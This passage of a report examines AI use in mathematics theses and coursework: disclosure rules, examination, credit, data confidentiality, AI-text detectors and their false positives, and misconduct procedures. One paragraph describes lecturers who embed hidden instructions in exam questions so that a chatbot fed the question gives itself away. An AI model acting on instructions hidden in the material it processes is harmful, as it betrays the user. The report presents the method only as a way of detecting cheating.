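Then $f$ has exactly one fixed point, a number $p$ with $f(p)=p$. The model's proof starts at any number and applies $f$ repeatedly. Each step is at most half as long as the one before, so the numbers approach a limit, and $f$ maps that limit to itself. There can't be two fixed points, because $f$ would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place.

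Clara checks the proof, rewrites it, and finds a more general theorem. It is enough that applying $f$ some number of times, say $N$, halves distances, even if a single application stretches them. Write $f^N$ for $f$ applied $N$ times. By the lemma, $f^N$ has exactly one fixed point $p$, and

$$f^N(f(p)) = f(f^N(p)) = f(p).$$

So $f(p)$ is also a fixed point of $f^N$. Since there is only one, $f(p)=p$. Any other fixed point of $f$ would be a second fixed point of $f^N$, so $p$ is the only one.

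| Rules | May Clara use the model's proof? | What should she do? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera | Yes, though he advises limiting such use | Tell him and answer his questions |
| Geometers in Proofs and Prompts | Yes | Check every step, keep the prompts and answers, declare the lemma |
| University of Toronto | Only with written approval in advance | Describe the use fully in the thesis |
| University of Auckland | With her supervisors' explicit approval | Declare the tool, its purpose and how she verified the proof |
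| Université Laval | With her supervisor's agreement | Declare the use and how she checked the result |
| University of Alabama | Apparently | Write it up herself and disclose the help |
| University of Oxford | Unclear | Ask for authorisation and credit the model at the lemma |
| University of Bristol | Probably not | Ask the school's director for research students |
| *Annals of Mathematics* | Yes | Describe the proof and give its location |

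Oxford is a difficult case because students may not present AI-generated content as their own, even in paraphrase, unless somebody has explicitly authorised it. Clara could reply that she credits the model and so doesn't present the proof as hers. Oxford's declaration of authorship allows for work that the student has "otherwise indicated". She would still be wise to ask before she submits. Her note at the lemma might read:

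> Model X, version 2, produced the first proof of Lemma 3.2 on 4 May 2026. I checked and rewrote it. I found and proved the generalisation in Theorem 3.3 without a model. My supervisor approved this use in writing on 20 April, and I have kept the conversation for the examiners.

### What the examiners can find out

Oxford expects examiners to test whether a student understands the work "at a deep, technical level", and invites them to discuss the student's use of AI. They might ask Clara whether the lemma needs the factor of one half. It doesn't, since the same proof works for nine tenths. They could then ask what happens if $f$ brings any two numbers closer together, but not by a fixed proportion. The lemma then fails, because $f(x)=\sqrt{x^2+1}$ behaves this way but has no fixed point, as $f(x)$ is always greater than $x$. A student who had only memorised the model's proof would probably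 struggle with the second question.

Good answers show that Clara understands the lemma, but not that she could have found it, or even that she found Theorem 3.3 alone. A model could have supplied both the theorem and the counterexample, which she could then have studied for months. Giving her a new research problem on the day wouldn't settle this, because good mathematicians often need weeks to find a lemma. Her supervisor, who has watched her work for years, can provide better evidence.

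An oral examination can reveal undeclared AI use. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a case summary from the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales, describes a student who admitted to examiners that they had left AI help off the declaration form. The summary doesn't give the student's subject. Auckland's examiners may not run a thesis through outside detection software or upload any of it to an AI platform, so they have to rely on questions and report any concerns to the university.

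Mathematicians disagree about how much credit Clara deserves. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026) would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The lemma would then earn no credit, and her generalisation probably wouldn't either. This is especially hard on doctoral students, who could lose credit for work they did alone two years earlier because of a model released just before the examination. Etingof would give Clara full credit and full responsibility for the paper's results. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A. That is a fair point about research papers, but in a thesis it matters how much of the mathematics the student can do.

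The examiners could reasonably conclude that Clara has mastered the chapter and added a modest idea of her own. The lemma shouldn't prevent her from earning a doctorate if her other chapters contain substantial proofs that she found herself. But if every chapter starts from a main lemma supplied by a model, the examiners have little evidence that she can do research independently, however well she explains it. The geometers want universities to allow enough time for this assessment, before or during the defence, and to tell students in advance what examiners expect.

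### Should supervisors restrict AI?

Rivera's argument for restraint has support from people who are keener on AI. Etingof calls struggling with a problem a vital part of research, and thinks it matters more for people with less experience. Simon Fraser University tells students that "the struggle is the thing that makes you a scholar". The experiments on school mathematics also support the argument, because students did worse once they lost access to a model. However, nobody has run a comparable experiment on doctoral students in mathematics over several years.

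But students who don't use AI compete for jobs with people who do. In *You need to make AI guidelines for your lab*, Blekhman describes doctoral students who are under pressure to be productive and see peers in other laboratories using AI freely. Mathematics has fewer laboratories but a similar job market. If a model saves a competitor six months on routine calculations, a supervisor's ban could leave each of his students with one fewer paper, though his own job would not be at risk.

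In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not for leaving problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. In *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), Tarik Aougab does not try to persuade students either to use AI or to avoid it. He notes that nobody seriously proposed to stop teaching integration when computer algebra systems took over many calculations, and he advises students to divide their time between the old fundamentals and what may become new ones.

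The two sides disagree more about how long students should struggle without help than about whether they need to struggle at all. A sensible compromise would be for a student to prove her first substantial result without a model, then use models more freely and disclose that use. This might delay her by some months, but she would learn how to recover from getting stuck, and her examiners would have at least one chapter that shows what she can do alone. It wouldn't remove the disadvantage entirely, but hiring committees could reduce it further by reading one or two papers closely instead of counting papers.

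### Unpublished ideas

Losing an idea to a competitor can harm a doctoral student more than a professor, who usually has others. The student may have spent three years on the idea, and she needs a new result to graduate. The University of Auckland warns that sharing innovative ideas with an AI platform may let other people use them without attribution. Simon Fraser University says that many chatbots collect data by default, and recommends tools that let users opt out or, preferably, that run on a local computer.

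Oxford gives all its students ChatGPT Edu, with an assurance that OpenAI won't train models on their conversations, but warns them not to become complacent about confidential material. The warning is sensible, because a promise not to train on conversations doesn't limit who can read them or how long the company keeps them. Alfes and colleagues want university contracts to cover storage and access too, and suggest controlled environments for research that needs particular protection. The geometers mention open-source models, which students can install locally and use without sending their ideas to a company. The best of these are some months behind the leading commercial models.

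The idea may also belong to somebody else. A supervisor often suggests the thesis problem and may have shared an unpublished strategy for solving it, so a student who types both into a chatbot discloses her supervisor's ideas as well as her own. Etingof tells students not to upload non-public material without the owner's permission, and the geometers say the same about collaborators' drafts and private communications. At Auckland, supervisors likewise must not upload any part of a thesis without the candidate's knowledge. A student and supervisor could agree at their first meeting on which tools are acceptable for which material, and on where to keep the log of prompts, which will also contain the unpublished ideas.

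## How do universities decide whether a student broke the rules?

Universities usually treat forbidden AI use much as they treat copying. A marker reports a suspicion, somebody from outside the course investigates, the student answers the allegation, and an official or a panel decides on guilt and penalty. The student can appeal, first within the university and, in some countries, to an outside body. Mathematics departments often struggle to detect suspicious solutions, because a correct solution to a standard exercise looks much the same whoever wrote it.

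### What a marker notices

Under the University of Kent's *Types of Academic Misconduct*, markers tell the person who leads on misconduct which offence they suspect. One offence is using generative AI beyond what the assessment permits.

One clue that a student may have used a model is a method the course hasn't taught. For example, a first-year student might be asked to prove that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational. The lecturer's proof writes $\sqrt{2}$ as a fraction in lowest terms and shows that the numerator and denominator would both be even. The student instead applies Eisenstein's criterion, from a later algebra course, to $x^2-2$. By this criterion, $x^2+bx+c$ with integer coefficients has no rational roots if some prime $p$ divides both $b$ and $c$ but $p^2$ doesn't divide $c$. Here $p=2$ works. The student may have got this proof from a model, but may also have got it from a textbook or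 a friend in the third year.

A sign of AI use is stronger evidence when it appears in many students' work. In March 2026, Roberto Serrano of Brown University gave his mathematical economics course a take-home, closed-book midterm, after a shooting on campus had left some students afraid to sit in a classroom. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that the 86 students averaged 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, although Serrano had made the exam harder than usual. Serrano said one question has a "very simple, direct proof" (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*, The Brown Daily Herald, 2026), but ChatGPT and dozens of students gave a convoluted argument by contradiction.

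After Serrano announced that the final would take place in person, 27 students dropped the course, 22 of whom had scored 100 on the midterm. The remaining 59 averaged about 48 on the final. These figures are strong evidence that many students cheated, but much weaker evidence against any one student. The student with the highest score on the final got 95 on both exams. Serrano also found identical scripts, with marks lost on the same questions, from students who often studied together. This suggests that some had copied from each other instead of from a model.

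A Brown professor who suspected AI cheating voided the midterm for everyone and sent his evidence to the university, whose academic code committee called the incident "a wake-up call". Brown's spokesman said the committee investigates every reported violation. The university was still looking into the class in July, according to Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*.

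Some lecturers hide instructions in exam questions to catch students who use chatbots. *Alcorn State University Professor Catches 32 Students Using AI Chatbots On Midterm* (Michelle, 2026) covers a professor who embedded a prompt in a summer midterm and says it exposed students' reliance on AI. A student who pastes the question into a chatbot also pastes the hidden instruction, and the answer may then contain something no student would write. This can be good evidence, but it catches only students who don't read what they hand in. It could also mislead a blind student whose screen reader reads the hidden text aloud.

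Invented references are easier to act on. The *Academic Integrity Guide* (2026) from the UTMSU, a students' union at Toronto, explains that the university's code of behaviour lists false references as an offence. The university can therefore pursue a case without proving that a model invented the reference. This helps with projects and dissertations, but students rarely cite sources on problem sheets.

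### How AI detectors work

*Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) lists four ways to build a detector of AI-written text. An AI company can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's output that software can recognise. A detector can also compare a text with a database of known model outputs, or measure how predictable its words are, since models tend to favour likely ones. Finally, developers can train a classifier on many examples of human and AI writing, as the company Pangram does.

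The last two methods depend on the writer having choices, and a short proof offers few compared with the hundreds in an essay. Nearly everyone who proves that a sequence can't have two limits, for example, writes the same few lines. This leaves a classifier with little evidence beyond words like "let" or "suppose". A detector based on predictability may even flag an honest student, because a standard proof is predictable whoever writes it. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that detectors perform worse on short texts, but it didn't test them on proofs.

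Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) ran the best test so far of AI detectors on proofs, reported in *SnapJudge*. They removed passages from mathematical papers written before ChatGPT and had one of 15 models write a replacement for each, using the rest of the paper. The table gives the share of AI passages from five leading models that each detector caught.

| Detector | AI prose caught | AI proofs caught |
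|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| EditLens-Llama (classifier) | 24.5% | 0% |
| Pangram 4, as sold | 69.4% | 32.4% |
| Pangram 4, with a new threshold | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| SnapJudge (classifier that reads images) | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The researchers set every detector except the off-the-shelf version of Pangram to flag about one human passage in 1,000. Their own tool, SnapJudge, examines a picture of the typeset page, while the others received text extracted from a PDF, which scrambles formulas. When Huang and colleagues removed the mathematics from the source files, detection fell sharply, so formulas carry some trace of their author that most existing detectors can't read.

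This doesn't yet help someone marking homework. The passages came from typeset research papers, and the team discarded AI proofs of fewer than 50 words. A photograph of a first-year student's handwritten work has no typesetting to examine. The detectors also flagged 17 to 42% of a set of peer reviews that people wrote and a model only polished. A department that lets students correct their grammar with a model, as Radboud does, could therefore accuse students who followed its rules. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that a single score doesn't distinguish AI-written work from AI-assisted work.

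AI detectors vary widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the commercial detector GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to a master's programme, and it flagged virtually none of the essays written before ChatGPT. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested seven research detectors on pre-ChatGPT academic writing by non-native speakers and found false-alarm rates from 0.2% to 100%.

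Non-native English speakers have had reason to worry about AI detectors. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes an earlier test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the figure fell to 11.6%. Isley and colleagues found no such bias against international applicants with GPTZero, so at least one current tool seems much better on essays, but the same may not be true for proofs.

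Experienced readers are worse than good software at telling AI writing from human writing. Isley and colleagues tested admissions officers, who would have rated an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even a good detector's score is hard to interpret. Schnell asks what "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the probability that a model wrote the text, the probability that the student used a model at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-written. The probability that a flagged student cheated also depends on how many students in the class cheated.

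### How many innocent students does a detector flag?

Suppose 60 students in a class of 300 used a model where the rules forbade it, and a detector flags 80% of them, or 48 students. It will also flag about 2 of the 240 innocent students if its false positive rate is 1%, and about 10 if the rate is 4%. When fewer students cheat, innocent students make up a larger share of those flagged.

| Students who used a model | Users flagged | Innocent students flagged at 1% / 4% | Innocent share of all flagged at 1% / 4% |
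|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 2 / 10 | 5% / 17% |
| 30 | 24 | 3 / 11 | 10% / 31% |
| 6 | 5 | 3 / 12 | 38% / 71% |

A university rarely knows which row of the table applies. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports that Turnitin, which sells the detector many universities use, found some AI text in 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026. Only 10% were more than 80% AI-written. These figures cover all subjects, include permitted use, and come from the company's own software.

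The 80% detection rate in the table is also high for mathematics. At Pangram's 32% detection rate on proofs, the detector would catch about 19 of the 60 users and miss 41.

Now suppose the class hands in ten assignments. If errors are independent, the chance that an innocent student is flagged at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\% \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%.$$

Among 240 innocent students, that means about 23 at the lower rate and 80 at the higher one.

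The errors are probably not independent, because a student whose style triggers a false flag one week will write the same way the next. In the extreme case, a 4% error rate would mean that the same ten students were wrongly flagged every week. Fewer innocent students would come under suspicion, but each would have ten flags, which a panel could easily mistake for ten separate pieces of evidence. Errors can also cluster on one assignment if it asks for a proof that everybody writes in the same words.

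### What the university has to prove

Universities usually decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. arXiv requires much stronger evidence before it bans an author. Taken literally, the university standard would allow a student to be found guilty on a detector's result alone. In the class with 30 users and a 4% error rate, there is a 69% chance that a flagged student used a model, which meets the standard even though nearly a third of flagged students are innocent.

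The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for England and Wales asks panels, in its guidance *Casework note*, to weigh an AI detector's report against other evidence. The burden of proof is on the university. It should tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, and share all the evidence in time for them to respond. It should also give reasons for its finding and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough.

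Other evidence can include notes, drafts, file history, earlier work by the same student, and an interview. In mathematics the most useful draft is often a page of failed attempts. In the proof about two limits, a student probably did the exercise themselves if their draft shows that they first tried $\varepsilon = |a-b|$, saw that it gave no contradiction, and then halved it. But a model can invent false starts on request. Many honest students also throw such pages away, so missing drafts shouldn't count for much.

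The University of Toronto publishes its tribunal's decisions. Two of them show the whole procedure in mathematics courses, although both concern paid human help during supervised exams. *Reasons for Decision* in case 1721 begins with the April 2024 final in a course on abstract mathematics. The department had received a tip, and an invigilator then saw a student tilt the exam booklet in front of their chest for half an hour without writing, then write vigorously. Staff compared the scripts and found similarities that were very unlikely to be coincidental.

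In June the student met a professor acting for the dean and admitted only to copying from a neighbour. Another student confessed to paying an outside service and handed over photographs of the answers it had sent. The university brought charges in January 2025, and the student signed an agreed statement of facts in May. A panel of a chair, a professor and a student heard the case in January 2026, 20 months after the exam. It accepted the penalty both sides proposed: zero for the course, a five-year suspension and a note on the transcript for six years.

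Physical evidence can make such a case much easier to decide. In case 1573 at the University of Toronto (*Reasons for Decision*), a calculus instructor confiscated a student's smart watch in the middle of the final exam. The student's answers up to that point were virtually identical to those of two classmates, and she wrote almost nothing afterwards. The tribunal recommended expulsion, mainly because she had planned and paid for the help. Earlier, when she contradicted her signed statement while speaking over a poor internet connection, the tribunal had adjourned the hearing on its own initiative so that she could get legal advice.

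Penalties for using AI are often lighter. The University of Waterloo's *Summary of Discipline Cases* for 2024–25 includes a first-year student who used AI on a midterm and a final, together worth 60% of the course, and got zero on both. Another student looked at ChatGPT on a phone during a quiz and lost the quiz mark and a further 5% of the course grade. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 cases in 2024/25. Imperial found 12 of them proven, and the penalties ranged from an informal reprimand to one expulsion. None of the cases came from the Faculty of Natural Sciences, which includes mathematics. This may be because its students rarely cheat with AI, or because nobody can prove it from a problem sheet.

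Some accusations bypass the formal procedure. According to The Eyeopener (2026), the ombudsperson's office at Toronto Metropolitan University reported that some instructors had penalised students without telling the academic integrity office. A student penalised this way doesn't get formal notice or a hearing.

### When students dispute the decision

The best-documented disputes over AI come from outside mathematics. Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript said "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she thinks this was one reason she did not get a graduate post. Integrity officers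 also asked students for their internet search histories.

The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any that rested only on Turnitin's detector. Emails and documents that Bergin describes suggest that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone, and one paramedic student says he received no other evidence. Both accounts could be partly true if the university dropped such cases only after someone senior had looked at them. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025, no longer asks for search histories, and has said it regrets the effect of the delays.

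A University of Melbourne student gave the student union, UMSU, a similar account, which doesn't include the university's side. The student said that Turnitin flagged their work, that the hearing lasted about five minutes and consisted of one question, and that the university dropped the allegation the following week.

In England and Wales a student who has lost an appeal can complain to the OIA. Its published cases on AI mostly concern essays and dissertations.

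| Work | What the university relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Essay by an autistic student | Detector, the essay itself, and earlier essays, some of which it hadn't shared | OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then cleared the student |
| Coursework by an international student | Detector, then an interview long after submission | OIA upheld the complaint and recommended a fresh decision |
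| Assignment by an international student | Detector and an interview that the panel misreported | OIA partly upheld the complaint and recommended a fresh decision |
| Postgraduate essay | Detector and invented references | OIA settled the complaint after the university offered to reconsider |
| Dissertation | The student's admission and draft notes | OIA rejected the complaint, and the mark of zero stood |

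The OIA mainly asked whether the university had been fair, and left it to the university to decide whether the student had used AI. The autistic student pointed out that the same software had already flagged another essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own work. One would expect this if a detector's errors depend on a person's writing style. In the partly upheld case, the student said they had looked up synonyms on Google, and the panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The postgraduate had supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts, but the university hadn't explained why these did not persuade it.

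The OIA chose these cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often universities make mistakes. It says complaints about AI remain few. It reported receiving 4,234 complaints of all kinds in 2025 and taking an average of 81 days to deal with each one. That is in addition to the time the university took.

### Would a conversation work better?

An interviewer could ask the student who used Eisenstein's criterion why the same argument doesn't prove that $\sqrt{4}$ is irrational. The criterion doesn't apply to $x^2-4$ because the constant term is divisible by $2^2$ as well as by 2. The student should see this fairly quickly if they understand the proof, but probably won't if they copied it unread.

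As in a thesis examination, a student who answers well shows that they understand the work, but not that they wrote it. Poor answers are weaker evidence against the student the longer the university waits, because people forget even proofs they found themselves. The OIA wants universities to allow for this and to ask how the student prepared the work. In the case of the late interview, the university had asked only about the subject and relied solely on the answers.

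The staff time needed depends on which students the department interviews. A 15-minute interview with two members of staff takes half an hour of staff time, so seeing all 300 students once would take 150 hours. Seeing only the 58 or so whom a detector flags at the 4% error rate would take 29 hours, but about ten of them would be innocent students called in under suspicion. The department could instead pick 30 students at random for each of ten sheets, which would also take 150 hours. Someone who uses a model every week would then have a 65% chance of being interviewed at least once. Random selection needs no detector, and an invitation doesn't imply an accusation.

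Random selection won't help a student who goes blank when questioned. The autistic student in the OIA's case also had anxiety and depression, had recently been bereaved, and couldn't attend the disciplinary panel. A department could offer such students written questions in a quiet room, extra time or a companion. It should also tell everyone beforehand that the questions will be about the submitted work. Even then, poor answers in a 15-minute interview are too little evidence for a penalty that could end a degree.

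Some instructors prefer to remove the reason for cheating on homework. Serrano no longer counts it toward the grade, and a Fields medallist at Berkeley has stopped grading it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating*. Grades then depend on exams, where students still cheat. By September 2025 Toronto's tribunal had published 17 cases involving hidden cameras and similar devices, according to The Varsity's *Deemed admission of guilt among major additions to academic offence process* (2025). Two of the exams were in statistics and one was in mathematics.
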